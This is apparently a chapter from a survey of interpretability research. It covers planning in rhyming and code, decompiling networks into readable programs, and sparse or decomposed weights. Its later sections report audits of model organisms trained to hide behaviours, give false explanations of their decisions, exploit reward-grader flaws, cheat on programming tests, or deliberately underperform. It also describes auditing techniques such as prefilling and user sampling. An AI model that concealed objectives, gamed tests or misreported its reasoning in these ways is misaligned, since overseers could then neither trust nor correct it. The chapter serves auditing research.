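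Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its "habit" features affected the output only at the last word, so by the researchers' criteria it had improvised. The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In a task that required sorting pairs by their second element, features for a "1" that it would need later were already active when it wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. A finding of improvisation is less certain than a finding of planning, because the method can detect a plan only if the sparse autoencoder has a feature for the planned word.

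In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) go much further and argue that planning is universal. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and in all of them, steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second. That doesn't by itself require a plan, since a model that used the first line only when producing the rhyme would respond in the same way.

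Their other evidence is more convincing. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to complete them. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with. The earlier words in the second lines must already have led toward that rhyme.

The disagreement may partly be about how far ahead the preparation starts. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme to later words, which mattered mostly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in larger Qwen models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Both results fit a model that prepares its rhyme over a few words, which is planning, but less than Haiku's "rabbit" features suggest.

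In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to find where models represent the coming rhyme in a couplet. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme better from activations at the line break than from those at the next word. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes changed much.

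In that model, patching the rhyming word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The effect peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of completions took the new rhyme (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). This estimate is rough because it rests on five pairs of prompts. Most of the transfer went through five attention heads, and patching those heads produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break did almost nothing, while patching the rhyming word worked in every layer.

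Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. So Haiku's early choice of rhyme has a counterpart in a few open models but isn't typical of them. Size alone doesn't explain which models choose the rhyme early, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma does and the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

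All these studies concern what happens inside a model between one word and the next. *The Depth Ceiling*, a 2026 study of latent planning, turned off the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 so that the model had to solve the study's tasks without writing intermediate steps. With reasoning on, a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token has its own attribution graph. A graph for the final answer might show little more than the model copying a result from the previous line. To explain the decision, researchers would have to find the earlier tokens where the reasoning took a decisive turn and trace those as well.

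The written steps can't simply replace the graphs, because the model may have settled on its answer before writing them. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. Hanna and Ameisen think a graph traced back from the answer may be enough when the answer is a single token. But a hidden goal might never show up in a single revealing token. For such cases, they suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion.

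Hanna and Ameisen think reinforcement learning may also put more pressure on reasoning models to plan internally, because a model that learns from text it has written itself has to continue from its own mistakes. In ordinary pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake has little effect on its later predictions. They could not study unfaithful reasoning in the Qwen-3 models they traced, because models of up to 14 billion parameters did poorly on such complex tasks.

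## Turning networks into readable programs

An attribution graph explains a network's answer to a single prompt, whereas a program covers every input of a given kind. The rules and decision trees that researchers fit to a network's behaviour also cover every input, but they can reach the same answers by a different procedure from the network's. Several groups have tried to produce a readable program along with evidence that the network runs it.

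### A language for transformers

A transformer processes all positions of a text at once and has no loops that run until a condition is met, so ordinary code describes it badly. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts.

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. `tokens` holds the text and `indices` holds the position numbers. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as a feed-forward block does. `select` and `aggregate` together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. `selector_width` counts the marked positions.

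Two lines are enough to count how often each token occurs:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same_token)
```

If each letter of "hello" is a token, the first line produces the marks in this table and the second adds up each row:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
| e | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| l | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| l | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
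| o | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

An attention head can only average, so a real transformer needs two steps to count. Suppose the text begins with a special marker, and each position divides its attention equally among that marker and the $k$ positions it selects. The marker's share is $1/(k+1)$. For the letter l, $k$ is 2, so the share is 1/3, which a feed-forward block can convert back to 2.

Training won't necessarily find such a program. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a harder counting task, both to give the right answers and to match the attention patterns of their own program. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with similar patterns, but it didn't have to find them from the answers alone.

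### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each variable can take. It turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head. Then it assigns these parts to layers so that each result is computed before another part uses it, and outputs the weights.

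One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the share. A feed-forward block computes whether the current token is "x", and an attention head averages that value over the text so far to get the share.

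Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because their algorithm is known, but they are much tidier than trained ones. Every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. When Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. Sun and Toneva note that Tracr often produces more layers than the program needs.

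This tidiness also limits attempts to translate weights back into programs. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generates random RASP programs, compiles them, and uses the pairs of code and weights to train a model to decompile. A model trained on these pairs may not work on networks whose weights were learned rather than compiled, because training arranges weights differently.

### From hidden states to Python

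In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs from trained recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form. It then runs the network on many inputs and collects its hidden states, the vectors the network updates after each symbol.

If the network is tracking bits or whole numbers, these states should form tight clusters. In a network that added two binary numbers digit by digit, 10,000 states fell into four clusters, the number that two bits would produce. For whole numbers, MIPS looks for regular spacing. The states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

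Once each state has a discrete value, the network's update rule becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it. For binary addition it found:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next two digits, and `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable `a` is the digit to write down and `b` is the carry, although MIPS doesn't label them that way.

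Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS recovered a program for running addition modulo 3 but not for any modulus from 4 to 8. It also failed when a network stored continuous quantities, as in the tasks that involved tracking which number had occurred most often.

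A task counted as solved if the program's answers were all correct, so the score doesn't measure how well the program matches the network's internal steps. That match depends on choices in how MIPS builds the program. For a network that added the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplifying step produced a program that started from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixed five variables at each update. With the simplifying step, the five variables held the last five numbers. The network's activations were closer to the first version, and the second describes the same computation in simpler coordinates.

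The method would also be hard to scale. To interpret clusters as bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to them, and the number of assignments grows from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four. The largest network tested had a hidden state of 81 numbers.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with small transformers trained by standard methods. They first rewrite each transformer in full in a dialect of RASP that allows weighted averages. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling step in each layer. Every route that information can take through the layers gets its own variable, so a model with four layers and four heads per layer became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

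Next they remove whatever has little effect on the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with standard operations such as "same token" or "previous position". They accept the resulting program if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counts. The program of 16 million lines, which found the most frequent character in a string, shrank to three lines. A one-layer model trained on the same task yielded an equivalent three-line program.

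Another program copies a string in which no token repeats. At each position, it first records the preceding token. After copying the "k" in "k m r", it finds the position where it recorded "k" and writes the token there, "m", next.

Some programs keep a learned function that matches no standard operation, so even a short program can contain a step that people have to work out from examples. One such program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. Its learned function then allows another opening bracket only if opening brackets outnumber closing brackets by less than four times the number of start markers. Since each text has exactly one start marker, this enforces the limit of four.

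Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least some models worked on the longer strings, and the researchers could decompile all of these models. They could also decompile the models for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) that carried over to longer strings. None of the models that failed on longer strings yielded a program. They think these models probably rely on heuristics that can't be written as a short program.

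That may be right, but the test is especially hard for such models, because the program also has to reproduce their mistakes on long strings. When the researchers required a match only at training lengths, they did recover programs from some of these models. The method can also fail for technical reasons. It produced programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not up to 3, because the researchers could not make the rescaling step in that model linear.

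A program that matches the network's outputs can still omit part of the network's computation. If a network computes its answer twice, as the earlier XOR network did, this method could remove one computation and produce a program that describes only the other.

### Training networks to be readable

Decompiling is easier if training can only produce networks that correspond to a program. Friedman and colleagues introduced such networks, called Transformer Programs, in 2023. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes them as discrete transformers that gradient-based training can still optimise. According to Sun and Toneva, the constraints allow only weights that compile to valid RASP. Each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and attention selects a single position instead of spreading over several. The network and the program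 are equivalent by design, so researchers don't have to establish this afterwards, but the network can learn only what fits these constraints.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons, and a person can trace the connections it has.

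The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer, while they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers removed the circuit but left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

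The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, so the same brackets give a weaker signal in a longer text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error they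 had not yet seen is better evidence for the circuit than a good fit to known behaviour.

The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Even so, the parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no role in the bracket task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have a readable function, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

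A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, making more of them zero lowers the model's ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the level of the best ordinary ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model switched marks. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

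### Starting from a known algorithm

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start with an algorithm instead of looking for one after training. The initial weights of their texture classifier implement the scattering transform. This algorithm filters an image for ripples of a given size and direction, takes the strength of the response at each point, and can filter the result again before averaging over an area. The averages describe features of the texture, such as how much fine diagonal striping it has.

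Real textures don't fit the theory behind the algorithm exactly, so the researchers then train the network on data while limiting how far its weights can move. If $\Theta_0$ is the initial list of weights and $\Theta$ the final one, they control

$$\lVert \Theta - \Theta_0 \rVert_2 \le R.$$

They prove that, under a stability condition, the gap between the network's error on training images and its error on new ones has an upper bound proportional to $R$ divided by the square root of the number of training images. Halving $R$ lowers the bound as much as using four times as many training images.

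They say that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. But a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee this. In the lender's network, raising the district neuron's weight on A4 from 0 to 0.2 is a tiny change compared with the weight of −100 that follows it. Yet for an applicant from A4 with £18,000 to spare, it lowers the score from 8 to −12, and the lender starts refusing people in a fourth district. To know whether training has preserved the algorithm, researchers would have to check what each step computes afterwards.

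### Codes in the signs of weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, read small networks from their weights, without running them, mostly by looking at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. The networks learned Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not".

They propose that a network gives each "and" a code, meaning a set of neurons that all receive the inputs it combines. A small example is the formula "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)". Let three neurons add up the inputs marked + below, subtract 1 and apply ReLU:

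| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | + | + | + | + |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | + | + |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, neurons 1 and 2 both have the value 1, for a total of 2. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true, only neuron 2 is active and the total is 1. A threshold of 1.5 gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. Neuron 2 looks polysemantic because it responds to mixtures of all four inputs, but the formula can be read from the columns, where inputs that belong together have the same pattern of signs.

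Adler and colleagues found such codes in trained networks much more often than expected by chance, and for some types of formula they recovered the whole computation. The codes may also explain why accuracy falls as formulas grow, since a fixed number of neurons can hold only a limited number of codes with little overlap. Nearly all of this work is on networks with one hidden layer, though there are some early results for networks with an extra embedding layer. Signs also leave out the size of each weight, which can decide a case, as the size of the district deduction does in the lender's network.

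### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies to language models. A weight matrix $W$ normally has no obvious parts, so the method writes it as a sum of simple ones:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each component $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, from the incoming activations and writes along another, $u_c$. The first layer of the lender's network would split into two components, one that reads spare income and writes to the income neuron, and another that reads A2, A3 and A5 and writes to the district neuron.

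A matrix can be split into components in endless ways, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others must not change the output. The last requirement helps detect components that are wrongly labeled idle. For example, if one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. During training, the paper's method, VPD, searches for the removals that change the output most.

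Researchers decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into components. Some components in its attention blocks were spread over several heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers traced how components work together to choose a gendered pronoun or close a bracket, and edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

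In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extended the approach to an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3-8B, but tested it on only one of the model's weight matrices. Their method, ASPD, links each component to a feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final answer. To measure readability, they showed a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62 per cent of the time for ASPD's components and 20 per cent for VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

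Cao and colleagues left out VPD's removal requirement because it had mixed or harmful effects on their results. Their components are easier to label, but it is less certain that the ones marked as idle on an input do nothing.

### Size, cost, checks and names

The methods that work on an existing network, or on a sparse one, compare as follows:

| Work | Largest network | Cost in performance | How researchers check the account | Where the variables come from |
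|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent, 81 hidden units | None on solved tasks | Outputs | Clusters, read as bits or integers |
| Huang and colleagues | Four-layer transformers | Program may differ on up to 10% of inputs | Interventions to shorten the program, outputs to accept it | Mostly tokens and positions |
| Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Interventions on internal nodes | People label nodes afterwards |
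| Adler and colleagues | Mostly one hidden layer | None to the network | Patterns in the weights | Inputs of a chosen formula |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters, whole model | None to the network, but the copy is approximate | Removal of components | Labels added afterwards |
| Cao and colleagues | One matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model | None to the network, but the copy is approximate | Interventions on components | Learned features, labelled afterwards |

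Only the first two methods produce code that a person could run on new inputs, and both have worked only on networks trained for a single task. The code's variables are readable partly because the tasks supply them. A network that adds binary numbers almost has to represent something like a carry digit, and a network that copies strings works with tokens and positions. Researchers who recovered the modular addition algorithm by hand had the same advantage.

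Language models have no such ready-made list of variables, so the methods that work on them produce parts that people must then name. These parts are closer to the model's computation than a fitted tree is, and the bracket circuit shows that people can use them to make new predictions. But Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and Huang and colleagues doubt that any simple program could describe a whole language model. They think a model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, such as copying, but nobody has yet extracted one with their method.

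## Tests with planted rules: inside access against questioning alone

When researchers extract a circuit or a short program from a language model, they have no known correct answer to check it against. They can create a test with a known answer by training a rule into a model and asking someone who doesn't know the rule to find it. Such a model, called a model organism, is an ordinary language model that has learned one extra rule. Searching it is therefore more like a real audit than searching a transformer compiled by Tracr, which contains only a known algorithm.

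Researchers can also use planted rules to test whether looking inside a network is worth the effort, since an auditor can often learn a lot just by questioning the model.

### A fair comparison

Suppose the lender replaces its small network with a language model and trains it to refuse applicants from A2, A3 and A5. An auditor runs a white-box tool that ranks the inputs by importance, sees the postcode at the top and works out the rule. If the model writes "because the applicant lives in A2" whenever anyone asks for a reason, the auditor could have found the rule without the tool. A white-box tool may therefore appear to help when better questions would have done as well, a problem that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

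A tool also helps less when an auditor can ask more questions, and an auditor who could submit thousands of applications would hardly need one. A fair test therefore gives every auditor the same number of decisions to study and controls what the model writes about itself, so that only the tool's output differs.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much that output can add. Let $D$ be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation and $W$ the output of the tool. The auditor has to predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. With $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor,

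$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has everything else. Inside access can raise accuracy only if it supplies information that the examples and the explanation lack. If it supplies 0.02 nats (the result of a fair coin toss supplies 0.69), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule completely and truthfully, $I$ is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

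The limit applies to perfect predictors. A real auditor may miss something in the examples that a tool could point out, or may fail to use new information that a tool supplies.

### Hidden decision trees

For their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow its own hidden decision tree. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each case has ten named fields, such as price and colour, of which five are numbers and five have two possible values. A tree of depth 3 tests the same three fields on every path, though their order and thresholds can differ between branches. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95 per cent of new cases.

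A third of the models learned from decisions alone. Another third also learned to give a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give the right decision with a false reason, which came from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one.

The auditor was a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the audited model's decisions and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 other cases. This resembles TREPAN's task, except that the auditor could not request more labels. The researchers ran each white-box tool on the same ten cases and added its output to what GPT-5.1 received. To test questioning, they started the audited model's answer with its own decision and the word "because", and let it finish the sentence.

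The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the auditor predicted correctly. The columns for the four depths cover only models trained without explanations.

| Extra information | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | No explanation, average | True explanation, average | False explanation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
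| The model's stated reason | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

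Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the reasons they gave were true. When the reasons were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods beat the examples alone by about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing never gained more than half a point on average and sometimes made the auditor perform worse.

The gain from gradients is smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that draws 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the examples and combines their predictions by vote. With no inside access, it scored 78.5 per cent on the models with false explanations, compared with 78.7 for relevance patching. The program had the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees, but some of what relevance patching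 added may already have been in the examples.

### How relevance patching works

The plain gradient method measures how much a small change to the vector for each input word would change the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". It then adds up the results for the words in each field. A field that strongly affects the decision should get a high total.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, however, and can mislead where the network is far from linear. Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025 as a quick way to estimate what patching each part of a network would do. It works backwards from the output like an ordinary gradient calculation but changes the rules at the non-linear steps. For example, many networks multiply two numbers inside each neuron. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient credits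 each with 6, or 12 in total. RelP credits each with 3, so the total matches the product. It also treats attention weights and rescaling factors as constants.

In one of the simplest models, the rule was to buy any used car. In one case, RelP gave the car's condition a score of 7.85, price 6.82 and year 4.80. It ranked the right field first, but not by much, which is one reason the auditor needed results from several cases.

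### Why depth 4 defeats every method

At depth 4, every method in the table scored between 56 and 61 per cent. A program that copied the decision from the most similar example scored 59 per cent.

The main problem is that ten examples are too few. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests and 16 leaves. If a random case is equally likely to reach any leaf, ten cases will reach only seven or eight different leaves on average. Somebody who knew every test in the tree, but had to guess the decision at the leaves those cases missed, would be right about 74 per cent of the time. The auditor also had to work out which fields mattered and where each threshold lay.

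RelP helped the auditor identify the tree's fields but not much with the thresholds. At depth 4, 81 per cent of the fields the auditor named with RelP were in the real tree, compared with 50 per cent from examples alone, though it still found fewer than half of the tree's fields. The auditor's accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, because knowing that price matters is of limited use without knowing the price at which the decision changes.

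The number of examples also affects how useful a tool appears. With only three, RelP outperformed examples alone by about 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one. With more examples, all the methods improved and the gaps narrowed.

### Which field it is and whether it matters

Zhong and colleagues then investigated why most of the white-box tools had failed. In the car models, they used each tool to score every two-valued field, then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the hidden tree used it, which is the only one of the three that helps an auditor.

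| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the tree uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For the sparse autoencoders, the researchers counted how many of the highlighted features had descriptions that mentioned a given field. Among the distinctive features, an average of 110 mentioned the car's condition in models that ignored it, and 123 did in models that used it. None mentioned colour, whether or not the model used it. The counts mostly reflect how many features concern each subject, so an auditor who followed them would suspect the car's condition every time.

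Decoding a concept from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The model has to represent the car's condition to read the sentence, whether or not its decision depends on that condition. A gradient is computed backward from the decision, so a field that the tree ignores tends to get a low score.

The failures may be partly due to how the researchers presented the tools. They read the autoencoder's features through short, automatically written descriptions, and they had to cut the attribution graphs to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input. They also used ready-made dictionaries for Gemma instead of training new ones on the altered models. Better presentation might help, but an AI agent that spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, including several with autoencoder features, found no useful new source of information. Its best version beat RelP by one to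 two points.

Pando tests whether a tool helps people predict a network's behaviour, so even a perfect score wouldn't reveal the network's procedure. The planted tree determines which decisions are correct, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the fine-tuned network contains a tree. It might reach the same decisions with a collection of heuristics. An accurate account of the network's computation would raise a tool's score only if it improved those predictions.

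### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Pando's auditor knows the ten fields in advance and only has to find out how the model uses them, but a real auditor may have no idea what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one group of models favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

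To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on transcripts of conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A weaker form of this training showed the models evasive answers to copy, while a stronger form, called KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

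The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It did best with three "scaffolded" black-box tools, in which another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers:

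- Text completion drops the chat format and asks the model to continue a piece of raw text. The agent succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs.
- User sampling asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. The agent succeeded in 53.2 per cent.
- Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. The agent succeeded in 51.6 per cent.

These techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts for them itself. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

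User sampling worked especially well on the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the models had to write a user's message, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Following this lead, the agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two models.

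None of the white-box tools matched the scaffolded ones overall, but the comparison did not give them equal budgets. The 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, so one call to a scaffolded tool could put many new questions to the model, while the sparse autoencoder's results came from 50 general prompts chosen beforehand. Part of the scaffolded tools' advantage may come from asking more questions. Zhong and colleagues similarly object that without a limit on questions, it is hard to isolate what inside access adds.

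### How the training changes the ranking

White-box tools helped with some models and got in the way with others, depending on how the researchers had planted and protected the behaviour.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against disclosure | Average change with white-box tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | About zero |
| Documents | Stronger (KTO) | −3.5 points |
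| Transcripts | Stronger (KTO) | −3.8 points |

The black-box tools' results also varied by model. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs even after the stronger training. This is unsurprising, because these models had learned to predict documents about their own behaviour, and text completion has them write more of the same. On models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training, no tool outperformed chat by more than 2.1 points. The tools could have ranked quite differently on a benchmark with only one kind of model.

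An agent can also fail to use a helpful clue from a tool. Some of the models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In other runs, the tool itself was misleading. Steering models towards "honesty" produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

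The clues did sometimes help. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. With scaffolded prefilling, it succeeded in 15, so inside access was useful but not necessary.

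### The 2025 audit of a hidden objective

People tried to uncover planted objectives before AI agents did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

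The result shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but it is much weaker evidence about which tools they need. The teams differed in their access to the model, their skill and the ideas they happened to try first, and one model and four teams are too few to separate these influences. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. AuditBench uses Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of human auditors, which allows 896 runs with each tool, but a tool that confuses Haiku might still be useful to an experienced researcher.

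Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a later game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests. The value of inside access evidently depends on both what is hidden in the model and who is investigating it.

### Planted behaviours and learned ones

All these tests assume that a planted rule resembles one a model might learn in ordinary training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found reasons to doubt this when they compared the original Gemma with 80 of the Pando models that had learned from decisions alone. The Pando models' scores for conversation were 85.7 per cent of Gemma's. Their written reasoning on maths problems was also easy to tell apart from Gemma's, scoring 46.7 per cent on a scale where 100 means that a judge can't distinguish the two.

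Wang and colleagues then repaired much of the damage by retraining the models on the same trees, using pairs of better and worse answers. In one example, a released Pando model wrote nothing when asked for the reason behind its decision, while the retrained version gave one. A company's chatbot would normally write some reason, true or false. Pando's test of models without explanations may therefore partly reflect the damage.

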